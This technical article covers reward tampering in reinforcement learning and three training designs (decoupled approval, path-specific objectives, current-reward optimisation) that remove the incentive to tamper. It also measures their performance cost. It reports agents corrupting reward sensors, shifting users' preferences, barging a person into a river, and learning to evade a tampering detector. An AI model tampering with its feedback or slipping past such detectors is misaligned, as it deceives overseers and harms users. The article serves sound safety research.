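# The performance cost of decoupled approval and path-specific objectives in simulated environments

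## Background: feedback an agent can influence, and three designs that remove the incentive

Decoupled approval, path-specific objectives and current-reward optimisation are three ways of training a reinforcement learning agent so that it gains nothing by influencing the process that scores it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The score may come from a sensor, a human rater or the clicks of a website's users, and a capable program can sometimes score higher by changing the sensor, the rater or the users than by doing its task. All three designs remove this incentive by altering the training objective, which may also make the agent worse at its task. Researchers have measured that loss of performance in a handful of simulated environments.

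### Reinforcement learning in brief

A reinforcement-learning problem has an environment and an *agent*, the program that learns. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number, the *reward*. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might record where the dirt and furniture are, an action might be a turn of the wheels, and the reward might be one point per patch of dirt removed. The agent chooses its actions according to a *policy*, which assigns a probability to every available action in each state.

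Training aims at a policy with a high *return*, the total reward over an episode. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent chooses each action only for the feedback on that action; this is called *myopic optimisation*. The states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount make up a *Markov decision process*, the field's standard mathematical model.

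Q-learning, a common training method, estimates the *Q-value* of each action in each state, which is the return the agent would get by taking that action and then acting as well as it can. The agent then favours the action with the highest estimate. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, making an action more probable in proportion to the score that followed it. Both methods depend on the score for all information about the designer's intentions, so training makes any behaviour that raises the score more frequent.

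### When the agent can influence its feedback

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then reports the maximum reward. If the robot wanders into the shower once during training, the high reading makes it more likely to return and leave the house dirty, even if it understands nothing about electronics.

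A content recommender has the same weakness, except that it can influence a person instead of a sensor. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. A change in a user's tastes during the interaction is called a *preference shift*. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2022) argues that training over long horizons gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Tastes also change without any recommender, sometimes for good reasons, so a designer cannot simply penalise all change.

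Both examples fit a formal model that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, set out in full: the *corrupt-feedback decision problem*. It starts from an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward function describes the intended task. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $A_t$ and also submits a query $K_t$ to whoever supplies the feedback. The supplier's answer is the *true feedback*, $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\delta$ is a feedback function that the agent's designer chooses. What reaches the agent is the *observed feedback* $\tilde{D}_{t+1}$, which may differ from that answer. A *corruption function* $c$ describes how the one becomes the other:

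$$c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}) = \tilde{D}_{t+1}.$$

Where the sensor works, $c$ returns the true value unchanged, but in the shower it returns the maximum whatever the true value is. The agent's action helps determine the next state $S_{t+1}$, which is an input to $c$, so an action can raise the observed feedback without getting any work done. *Tampering* means changing the process that produces the feedback instead of doing the task.

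A *standard agent* submits the action it takes as its query, receives the reward for that action, and maximises the reward it observes, including any corruption. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that $c$ never alters anything, and most simulators build in that assumption. Kumar and colleagues drop it and separate two uses of reward that are normally combined. The agent learns from reward as feedback, which it may corrupt. The designers use reward as evaluation to measure how well the agent did the job, and in a simulator they can compute it from the underlying state, where the agent cannot corrupt it. The *true return* is the total reward under the intended reward function, regardless of the feedback the agent observed.

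No design can cope with every possible corruption function. Everitt and colleagues (2017) proved that if any corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image that reverses both the true rewards and the corruption function. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves identically and loses in one whatever it gains in the other. Every design therefore relies on some assumption about what the agent can corrupt. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that tampering in a given state shifts the score by the same amount whichever action is queried.

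### Delicate states and the path criterion

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the term *delicate state* for parts of the environment that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as the sensor and the user's tastes. They call the rest of the environment *robust state*. A reward can be hard to write because nobody can defend a ranking of the possible values, as with political opinions, or because the law forbids deliberate influence, as with a market price. It can also be unenforceable: a designer may add a penalty for breaking the sensor, but a broken sensor no longer reports the penalty.

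A causal influence diagram uses arrows to show the paths by which an agent's action can affect its reward. One path runs through the robust state, as when the robot sweeps, the floor gets cleaner and the reward rises. Another, the dangerous one, runs through the delicate state, as when the robot enters the shower, the sensor fails and the observed reward rises. Over several steps the robust and delicate states also affect each other, so a designer cannot block the dangerous path by leaving the delicate state out of the reward formula. For example, a recommender's reward formula may include only clicks, but users' tastes help determine what they click.

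Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned this picture into a test. Roughly, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if it could score higher by controlling $X$. For the formal definition, let $\mathcal{U}$ be the total reward, and let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the total reward when $X$ takes the value it would have had under some decision $d$ while everything else follows from the agent's actual choice. Given what the agent observes, $o$, the incentive exists if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

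$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid o].$$

Their path criterion replaces this calculation with a check of the diagram's arrows. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a reward. The "only if" half of the proof is short. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the reward, so the two expectations are equal.

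A diagram with such a path "admits" an incentive, meaning that the incentive exists for some numerical relationships between the variables, but perhaps not for the actual ones. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one is present. It also doesn't give the incentive's strength, which is one reason to run experiments. An incentive differs from an intention, although the same graphical conditions apply to both. An incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable, while *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to the reasons an agent chose its policy.

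### Three designs

*Decoupled approval* builds on earlier proposals by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Instead of a reward, the agent receives *approval*, a score that a person or model (the *approver*) gives an action based on its expected long-term consequences. Since the score already includes these consequences, the agent can optimise myopically. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from (nearly) the same policy. It carries out one and learns only from the approver's score for the other, the *query action*. Suppose the action carried out breaks the sensor and inflates the score. The query action receives that inflated score, but it is no more likely than usual to be a sensor-breaking action, so on average training does not favour breaking sensors. Uesato and colleagues compare this to having a supervisor score every proposed action before the agent executes it,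 except that the supervisor does not always have to be available.

A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action on reward that do not pass through the delicate state. The definition draws on Judea Pearl's work on causal effects along chosen paths. The designer picks a default action $\bar{a}$ and works out what the delicate state $Z$ would have been under it. A candidate action $a$ is then scored by the return $\mathcal{U}_{\pi, Z_{\bar{a}}, a}$, which is what $a$ would produce if the agent followed policy $\pi$ afterwards and the delicate state kept its default value. A recommender under this objective gets credit for a post that suits the user's tastes as they would have been anyway, but not for extra clicks gained by changing those tastes. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify this return, though a simulator can compute it. Designers have several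 ways to approximate the delicate state's default value.

A *current-reward agent* judges future outcomes by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. $R(S_t; \Theta)$ is the reward that a function with parameters $\Theta$ gives to state $S_t$. A standard agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ is the function in force at time $t$, so it can gain by rewriting the function to inflate later rewards. A current-reward agent choosing at time $k$ maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, which inflating the later function does not increase. Some versions consider how a changed function would alter their own later behaviour, which can give them a reason to protect the current one. Others plan as if the function will never change. The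 same idea applies when an agent can influence a user's preferences. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained, frozen model of the user's original preferences.

### What the designs have in common

Farquhar and colleagues compare the three designs by how each treats the delicate state. An ordinary objective scores an action using the value that the delicate state takes because of that action, while each of the three designs substitutes a value that the action did not cause. Suppose a post would raise a user's chance of clicking on similar posts from 50% to 60%. The ordinary objective credits the post with later clicks at the 60% rate. Current-reward optimisation, treating the user's tastes as the reward function, freezes the state and scores later posts at 50%. A path-specific objective uses the rate that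 would have followed from the default, perhaps 52%.

Decoupled approval fits the pattern less obviously. The agent samples two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and receives a score for the other, called the query. The condition of the sensor when the score arrives depends on the action carried out, so the query has no causal path to the sensor. Farquhar and colleagues therefore class decoupled approval as a path-specific objective whose default policy is the agent's current policy. The fit is slightly awkward, because they also say that the usual convergence proofs apply only if the substituted value does not depend on the current policy. Uesato and colleagues give a separate convergence proof for their Q-learning version, under their own assumption about corruption.

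Each design changes the training objective so that the agent is not rewarded for influencing the sensor or the user, but the agent's actions still affect them. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish having no incentive to change preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. The designs are therefore safe only where accidental influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and consider it hard to prove.

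### The alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is the performance given up by using a safer design instead of the best unrestricted one. Wiktionary's earliest citation for the term is a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* uses the term more broadly. It also counts development costs (such as researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback) and delay before deployment. Decoupled approval has high development costs because it needs an approver who can judge long-term consequences.

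There are reasons to expect all three designs to lose some performance. A myopic agent depends on its approver for all its foresight. Path-specific objectives give no credit for a change in the user's tastes, even one the user would welcome, and a current-reward agent plans with a reward function that its designers may be about to correct. The size of this loss, known as the alignment tax, affects whether anyone adopts a design. On the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes: if the tax is zero, there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system, and if it takes all the performance, alignment is functionally impossible. Most real cases should fall in between. Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a significant tax, so a technique that imposes one may go unused however well it works. Uesato and colleagues aimed for algorithms that solve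 the same tasks as current ones "at similar cost".

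## Choosing the comparison, the score and the number of runs

The alignment tax is the difference between two agents' scores, so its size depends on the choice of agents and on what the score measures. Training is also partly random, so a difference means little until the experimenter has trained each agent several times.

### The barging gridworld

Farquhar and colleagues show the effect of the score in a world small enough to solve by hand. An agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts, and it has three actions:

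- *Long way.* The ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The agent earns 1 point and the episode ends.
- *Short way.* The agent earns 10 points and the episode ends, but only if the path is clear. A person is standing on it, and while they stand there this action does nothing.
- *Barge.* The agent pushes the person into the river. This earns nothing in itself but opens the short way.

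A standard agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as the delicate state and scores each action as if the person had stayed on the path. On that assumption the short way earns no reward even after barging, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point. Measured by ordinary return, the sum of these rewards, it gives up 9 of the 10 available points, a tax of 90%.

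The rewards leave out the harm to the person, so Farquhar and colleagues also compute an "oracle" return, which subtracts 11 points for barging. On this measure, the standard agent scores -1 and the path-specific agent scores 1, the highest possible score. The tax falls from 90% to zero, although both agents behave as before.

The result depends on the size of the penalty. Before the penalty, barging scores 9 points more than the long way, so any penalty above 9 puts the path-specific agent ahead. Choosing a penalty of 11 therefore builds in the judgement that the agent should not barge. With a penalty of 5, the standard agent would score 5 and the tax would be 80%.

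In a world this simple, a designer could write the penalty into the reward and train an ordinary agent. Path-specific objectives are meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty or compute an oracle return. Farquhar and colleagues give no oracle return for their simulated recommender and instead report its accuracy and a measure of preference shift. Sensor tampering is easier to score because a simulator can compute the true return.

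A second version of the experiment makes the path-specific agent clumsy by giving it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes barges the person into the river by accident, and then deliberately takes the short way. It averages 1.43 on ordinary return, which looks like a 43% improvement, but 0.9 on oracle return, a 10% loss. These figures are consistent with an accident in roughly one episode in twenty, with each accident adding 9 points of reward and incurring the 11-point penalty. An agent that kept to the long way even after an accident would do worse, at about 0.5 on oracle return, because it would incur the penalty without collecting the 10 points.

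### Three kinds of loss

A single figure for the tax can mix three different things. One is the gain that the design is meant to forgo, such as the 9 points the path-specific agent gives up by not barging. Including those points in the tax would penalise the design for working as intended.

The same 9 points would be *legitimate performance lost* if the person would gladly step aside when asked and the agent had an action for asking. The agent could then earn the 10 points without harming anyone. But the path-specific agent would still score every action as if the person stayed put, so it would have no reason to ask and would still earn 1. Before choosing a score, the experimenter has to judge, for the task at hand, whether a lost point belongs to the first category or the second.

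The third is *slower learning*. A safer agent may reach the same final performance as an unrestricted one but need more training to get there. A score taken only at the end does not show this delay. Uesato and colleagues trained most of their agents for about 100 million steps and evaluated them once performance had levelled off, because they were studying incentives and not speed. A common alternative is the area under the training curve, which is the agent's average success over training. A low area can mean that the agent learned slowly, or that it learned quickly but levelled off at a poor result. Reporting the final score alongside the area distinguishes the two cases.

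### Four training conditions

Even with a suitable score, two agents are too few to identify the source of a performance loss, but four are enough. The experimenter trains one agent with the unrestricted objective and another with a restricted objective, such as decoupled approval, under secure feedback, where agents cannot influence their scores. The experimenter then trains a second pair with the same two objectives under corruptible feedback, where agents can influence their scores.

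Let $V$ be an agent's average true return, with $U$ or $R$ for the unrestricted or restricted objective and $s$ or $c$ for secure or corruptible feedback. The agent to beat is the secure-feedback agent, $V_{U,s}$, which has no restriction and no opportunity to tamper. The agent that someone would actually deploy is $V_{R,c}$. Adding and subtracting $V_{R,s}$ splits the gap between them:

$$V_{U,s} - V_{R,c} = \underbrace{(V_{U,s} - V_{R,s})}_{\text{price of the restriction}} + \underbrace{(V_{R,s} - V_{R,c})}_{\text{damage that remains}}$$

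The first bracket compares two agents that cannot tamper, so it measures only the performance lost to the restriction. The second compares the restricted agent's performance with and without corruptible feedback, so it measures how much damage the restriction fails to prevent. If the first is large, the designer needs a less restrictive objective or better approval. A large second bracket means the objective is not serving its purpose, even if the first is small.

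Uesato and colleagues tested all four conditions for one restriction, a tampering detector, which is not one of the three designs. Their agents collected apples in a simulated 3D room where the gap between two movable blocks encoded the feedback, so an agent could corrupt its feedback by pushing a block. The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering. The agent lost reward in proportion to the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that estimate passed 50%.

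With secure feedback, the unrestricted agent averaged 14.8 and the agent with the detector averaged 14.4. With corruptible feedback, they averaged 1.0 and 1.2. The total gap, from 14.8 to 1.2, is therefore 13.6, of which 0.4 comes from adding the detector and 13.2 is the damage that remains under corruptible feedback. The detector barely lowered the score under secure feedback, but it gave almost no protection under corruptible feedback. It had worked well on a standard agent it had not been trained with, firing in 98% of episodes, but an agent trained against it learned to shift both blocks a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, that agent tampered without ending the episode. The experiment did not run decoupled approval under secure feedback, so its gap cannot be split this way.

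The same design works for delicate states other than sensors if the simulator can prevent the agent from changing them. In the barging world, "secure" would mean a person whom the agent cannot move. Both agents would then take the long way and score 1, and both brackets would be zero. But if the person would willingly have stepped aside, making them immovable also denies the unrestricted agent the 10 points, so the comparison no longer shows the lost opportunity. Similarly, fixing users' tastes in a recommender simulation hides the value of any change they would have welcomed.

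Many comparisons use only the corruptible column and report that the safer agent beat a standard agent that tampers. That result shows that the restriction helps, but says little about its price. In the same notation,

$$V_{R,c} - V_{U,c} = (V_{U,s} - V_{U,c}) - (V_{U,s} - V_{R,c}).$$

A restricted agent's advantage over the tampering agent equals the points the tampering agent loses by tampering, minus the total gap. In the apple-collecting task, tampering lowered the standard agent's score by 13.8 points. A restricted agent that averaged 7 would score seven times as much as the standard agent but less than half as much as the secure-feedback agent. An experimenter can also widen the advantage by making tampering easier, without improving the design.

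### How far tampering pulls down an unprotected agent

Two gridworld papers from November 2026 illustrate how low the tampering baseline can be. Both use MiniGrid, a standard set of small gridworld tasks, and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents a bonus modelled on hunger. The agent has three "needs", for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need grows over time, and the agent gets a reward for relieving it, which helps it reach the goal. Metoyer then changed an action that normally does nothing so that it relieves all the needs at once. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training.

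In one condition, adding the reset cut the number of solved runs from 20 of 20 to 1 of 20. Across four DoorKey conditions, which differed in how fast the needs grew and whether PPO rescaled its learning signal, the number fell from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. In a second task, KeyCorridor, it fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

The incentive to tamper can't fully explain these losses. The bonus at each step is the fall in the drive, which is the sum of the squared needs. Over an episode, these falls add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an agent can collect at most the starting drive of 0.75, however often it presses the reset. Metoyer checked 200 layouts for each task at the settings where agents had the reset. In every layout, some route that pressed the reset once or twice and then solved the task returned at least 1.46. A perfect optimiser would therefore tamper briefly and still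 reach the goal.

PPO did not find that policy. Its actions stayed close to random, and in the condition with 1 solved run it pressed the reset on about 6% of steps, compared with 14% for a random policy. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, which is a safer description than learned tampering. His untested explanation is that near-random pressing already collects almost the whole bonus, and these frequent small rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. In the four-condition design, the damage from corruptible feedback can therefore include a learning failure as well as the effect of bad incentives, while a causal influence diagram describes only the incentives.

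In the same experiments, learning was clearly slower when each press of the reset deducted 0.1 points. All 20 runs again solved the task, so counting solved runs would show no loss, but the area under the training curve was 0.601, compared with 0.901 when there was no reset.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, asked whether an automatically chosen bonus would hold up better. A search tried different settings of a similar bonus in worlds without a reset and kept one that helped agents learn. Adding a free reset to DoorKey cut solved runs from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20 and the area from 0.829 to 0.136. The search could not have selected against this shortcut because its worlds did not contain it. Metoyer had preregistered the prediction that the area would collapse.

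Both papers cover small tasks and a single learning method, with a reset that is always available. Neither tests decoupled approval, path-specific objectives or current-reward optimisation, but both include a crude restriction in which the agent is trained on the task reward alone, without the bonus, and so gains nothing from the reset. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, this agent solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 for the tampering agent. It would therefore pass a test that compared it only with the tampering agent, even though the agent with the bonus and no reset solved the task in 20 runs.

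| Experiment and restriction | Score | $V_{U,s}$ | $V_{R,s}$ | $V_{U,c}$ | $V_{R,c}$ | Price of the restriction | Damage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues: path-specific objective | Oracle return | 1 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uesato and colleagues: tampering detector | True return | 14.8 | 14.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 13.2 |
| Metoyer: bonus removed | Area under training curve | 0.901 | 0.438 | 0.042 | 0.438 | 0.463 | 0 |

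The two secure entries for the barging world follow from its payoffs. Metoyer trained the agent without a bonus only once per seed, and the table uses that agent's score twice because the reset does not affect its reward.

### How many runs

Two training runs of the same algorithm can end with quite different scores if they start from different *seeds*, the numbers that set the sequence of random choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, a 2017 study of reproducibility, reports ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five. The difference between the groups was significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds varied.

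A rule of thumb from drug trials gives the number of runs needed. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, proposed

$$n = \frac{16 s^2}{d^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs for each agent, $s$ is the standard deviation of the score across runs and $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With that many runs, a test at the 5% significance level has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size $d$. That chance is called the test's *power*.

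The rule follows from the standard error of the difference between two averages of $n$ runs, which is $\sqrt{2s^2/n}$. A difference counts as significant if it exceeds about 2 standard errors. For the observed difference to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference $d$ has to be 0.84 standard errors above it, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So $d = 2.84\sqrt{2s^2/n}$, and solving for $n$ gives the rule.

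As a worked case, take the searched bonus on DoorKey. Over 20 runs without a reset, Metoyer found an average area of 0.837 with a standard deviation of 0.058. Suppose a safer design has the same spread, and the experimenter wants to detect a tax of 5%, which is 0.042. Then

$$n = \frac{16 \times 0.058^2}{0.042^2} \approx 31$$

runs for each agent. A tax of 10% would need about a quarter as many. The answer also depends heavily on the task. On UnlockPickup, a harder task in the same paper, the average was 0.349 and the standard deviation 0.187, and detecting a 5% tax would take about 1,800 runs for each agent.

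The rule also works for counts of solved runs, with $p(1-p)$ in place of $s^2$, where $p$ is the average of the two success rates. About 6 runs per agent would be enough to detect a fall from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Detecting a fall from 100% to 90% would take 76 runs per agent, so the number of solved runs is a poor measure of a small tax.

Researchers usually hope to find that a safer design does not reduce performance, but a test that finds no significant difference does not establish this. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) points out that such a result may only mean that there were too few runs. It is better to report a confidence interval for the tax and see which values it rules out. In the DoorKey case, the 31 runs per agent that serve to detect a tax of 5% or more also give a 95% interval of about 0.03 either side of the estimate. If the true tax is zero, that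 interval has roughly an 80% chance of excluding a tax of 5% or more.

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, because the results of different algorithms rarely have the same spread. In Lehr's rule, the average of the two variances can replace $s^2$. They also note that false positives accumulate when a study makes many comparisons. One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, each test would use the 1% level, for which Lehr gives a constant of 23.5 instead of 16.

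The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, used 20 seeds on each of 8 tasks. The confidence interval shrank to about a quarter of its width between two seeds and five, and further seeds added little on most tasks. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement-learning post-training, measured a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs and calculated that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points would take about 99 seeds for each version. Five runs can reveal a collapse like those in Metoyer's gridworlds, but detecting a performance loss of a few percent takes dozens or more.

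Small samples also mislead when an experimenter uses them to choose settings. In Metoyer's search, scores based on three seeds per task ranked all three finalists from one search method above all three from the other. The order reversed on fresh seeds. Anyone who tunes a safer design and its baseline should therefore measure the tax on seeds not used for tuning.

Uesato and colleagues averaged two seeds for each agent. They evaluated each trained agent over 5,000 episodes, which measures that agent's performance precisely but doesn't show how another training run would have turned out. They report that returns differed by less than 1 point between seeds for nearly every agent. For n runs per agent with standard deviation s, Lehr's rule gives a smallest detectable difference of $4s/\sqrt{n}$. If the standard deviation were 0.5, two runs could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 points,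 and the real threshold would be higher because Lehr's approximation overstates the power of very small samples. The 13.2 points of damage that the tampering detector failed to prevent are far above this threshold. The detector's 0.4-point reduction in performance is well below it, and the true reduction could as easily be zero or a full point.

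## Decoupled approval: the algorithm and its measured returns

Uesato and colleagues wrote two decoupled-approval algorithms, one based on policy gradients and the other on Q-learning. They tested both on problems with a handful of states and then in the 3D apple-collecting room. In the room, the policy-gradient agent's true return was about 7% lower than the secure-feedback agent's, and the Q-learning agent's was about 20% lower. Neither figure cleanly measures the alignment tax, partly because of the algorithms and partly because of how the experiment supplied approval.

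### The policy-gradient version

At each time step the policy-gradient algorithm does four things:

1. It observes the current state $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ and a query $k$ independently from the current policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters.
3. It carries out $a$, which moves the environment to a new state $s'$. The approver scores the query, and the agent receives that score as $\tilde{d}$, possibly corrupted.
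4. It updates the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde{d}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ makes $k$ more probable, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. A high score therefore makes the queried action more likely, whichever action the agent took. If $k$ and $a$ were the same draw, this would be ordinary policy-gradient learning from approval, so existing code needs very little change.

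Other schemes separate feedback from action further than decoupled approval does. In the 2017 work by Everitt and colleagues, for example, the agent gets feedback about a randomly chosen state instead of the one it is in. Decoupled approval asks about the current state, so the approver evaluates situations the agent encounters, which should make learning more efficient.

The proof that the algorithm works assumes that corruption adds a fixed offset to the score, and that the offset depends only on the state the agent has moved into:

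$$\tilde{d} = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'},$$

where $\delta(s,k)$ is the approver's true score. A button that adds 10 points to whatever the approver says would fit this description. The expected update then splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{d}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\; \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

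The last term is a product of two averages because the offset depends on $a$, the gradient depends on $k$, and the algorithm drew $a$ and $k$ independently. The second of those averages is always zero. Writing it out gives

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

since the probabilities add up to 1 however the parameters change. So the corruption drops out, and the expected update is the same as it would be with secure approval.

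A problem with two states and two actions shows the difference this makes. The desirable action has a true approval of 1. The tampering action has a true approval of 0 and leads to a state where the score is 10 points too high. The probability of tampering, $p$, is a logistic function of a single parameter $\theta$. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$ for the tampering action and $-p$ for the desirable one.

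- *Without decoupling,* the agent observes 10 when it tampers and 1 when it doesn't. The expected update is $10\,p(1-p) - p(1-p) = 9p(1-p)$, which is positive, so training makes tampering more likely.
- *With decoupling,* both queries receive the same expected offset of $10p$, which cancels. Only the true approval remains, and the expected update is $-p(1-p)$, so training makes tampering less likely.

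At $p = 0.5$, the two updates are $+2.25$ and $-0.25$. The second is small because the true approvals differ by only one point, but it has the right sign.

The algebra also covers a case slightly outside the stated assumption, in which the house robot's short-circuited sensor replaces the score with a maximum instead of adding to it. If the executed action causes this with probability $q$, the maximum affects all queries equally and cancels in the same way. The expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to $1-q$ times its proper size, so learning slows down. If the sensor breaks permanently, $q$ becomes 1 and the agent stops learning.

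The offset cancels only on average, so individual updates still carry it and make training noisier. Uesato and colleagues prove that each expected update raises expected approval, but only for a simple policy that mixes two fixed ones in proportions the algorithm adjusts. With a neural network, even secure policy-gradient training can settle on a suboptimal policy, and so can the decoupled version.

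### The Q-learning version and its correction

The Q-learning version keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,k)$. Because the discount is zero, each entry estimates only the approval of action $k$ in state $s$. The algorithm again draws an action and a query independently. Each draw usually takes the action with the highest estimate and otherwise picks one at random. After receiving the score, the algorithm moves the entry for the query towards it:

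$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k) + \alpha\,\tilde{d}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{init}}}{M(s)\,\pi_K(k \mid s)}.$$

Here $M(s)$ counts the visits to the state so far, and $\pi_K(k \mid s)$ is the probability that the algorithm chose this query. Dividing by that probability is the *importance-sampling correction*. An action queried 5% of the time gets steps 19 times as large as one queried 95% of the time, so over time both estimates move at the same average rate. The query policy always keeps some random exploration, because dividing by a probability near zero would produce an enormous step.

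With the correction, the average change in an entry is $\beta\,(\delta(s,k) + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] - Q(s,k))$, where $\beta = \alpha_{\text{init}}/M(s)$ is the same for all actions. Subtracting one action's expression from another's cancels the corruption term, so the difference between the two estimates moves towards the true difference in approval. Uesato and colleagues prove that it converges to that value. The estimates may all be too high by the same amount, but this doesn't affect which action the agent chooses because it chooses by comparing them.

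Without the correction, the algorithm can learn to tamper even though the query never affects the corruption, because the current policy is a *confounder* that influences both the action the agent takes and the action it queries. When the tampering action has the higher estimate, the agent is likely to both take it and query it, so queries about tampering tend to coincide with inflated scores.

In the two-state problem, suppose the agent favours each action for half its steps, and each draw picks the favoured action 95% of the time. The expected offset is then 9.5 points while the agent favours tampering and 0.5 points while it favours the desirable action.

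| Query | Average score while tampering is favoured | Average score while the desirable action is favoured | Average over all queries of this kind | Average with both phases weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable action | 10.5 | 1.5 | 1.95 | 6 |
| Tampering action | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.05 | 5 |

The desirable action scores one point more in each phase. But nearly all the queries about it come from the phase with low scores, so its overall average is about 7 points lower. This is Simpson's paradox. The correction gives the two phases equal weight and recovers the true difference of one point.

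In a run, the phases alternate unevenly. While the agent favours tampering, its estimate for the desirable action rises slowly, because the occasional queries about that action also receive inflated scores. Eventually this estimate overtakes the other one and the agent switches. The scores are then no longer inflated, and because the agent now queries the desirable action at almost every step, its estimate for that action soon collapses. The agent goes back to tampering, which it favours on almost all steps.

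Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on this problem from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the agent favoured the desirable action more than 80% of the time.

| Algorithm | Runs above 80% |
|---|---|
| Decoupled Q-learning | 98% |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 15% |
| Non-decoupled Q-learning | 0% |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 95% |
| Non-decoupled policy gradient | 0% |

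These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The 15% came from favourable starting estimates. If the agent initially rates tampering as the worse action, it seldom tampers, so few scores are inflated and the true difference in approval can determine what it learns. The policy-gradient failures came from very unfavourable starting values, which left the agent exploring too little ever to learn.

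A causal influence diagram would not have revealed the missing correction. Farquhar and colleagues class decoupled approval as a path-specific objective, and it fits that description with or without the correction, because the path criterion applies to what an objective rewards and not to how an algorithm averages its data. Someone who measures the performance loss from decoupled approval with a faulty update rule would therefore attribute to the design a loss caused by the error in the rule.

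### A thousand random problems

The two-state problem was built to expose one fault, so for a broader test Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 problems, each with 10 states, 4 actions, and random rewards and transition probabilities. They made the corruption larger than the rewards. In each problem, they trained an ordinary Q-learning agent without corruption and used it as the approver. They then trained a decoupled and a non-decoupled policy-gradient agent on its approval, and counted a run as a success if the agent's true return exceeded 80% of the approver's.

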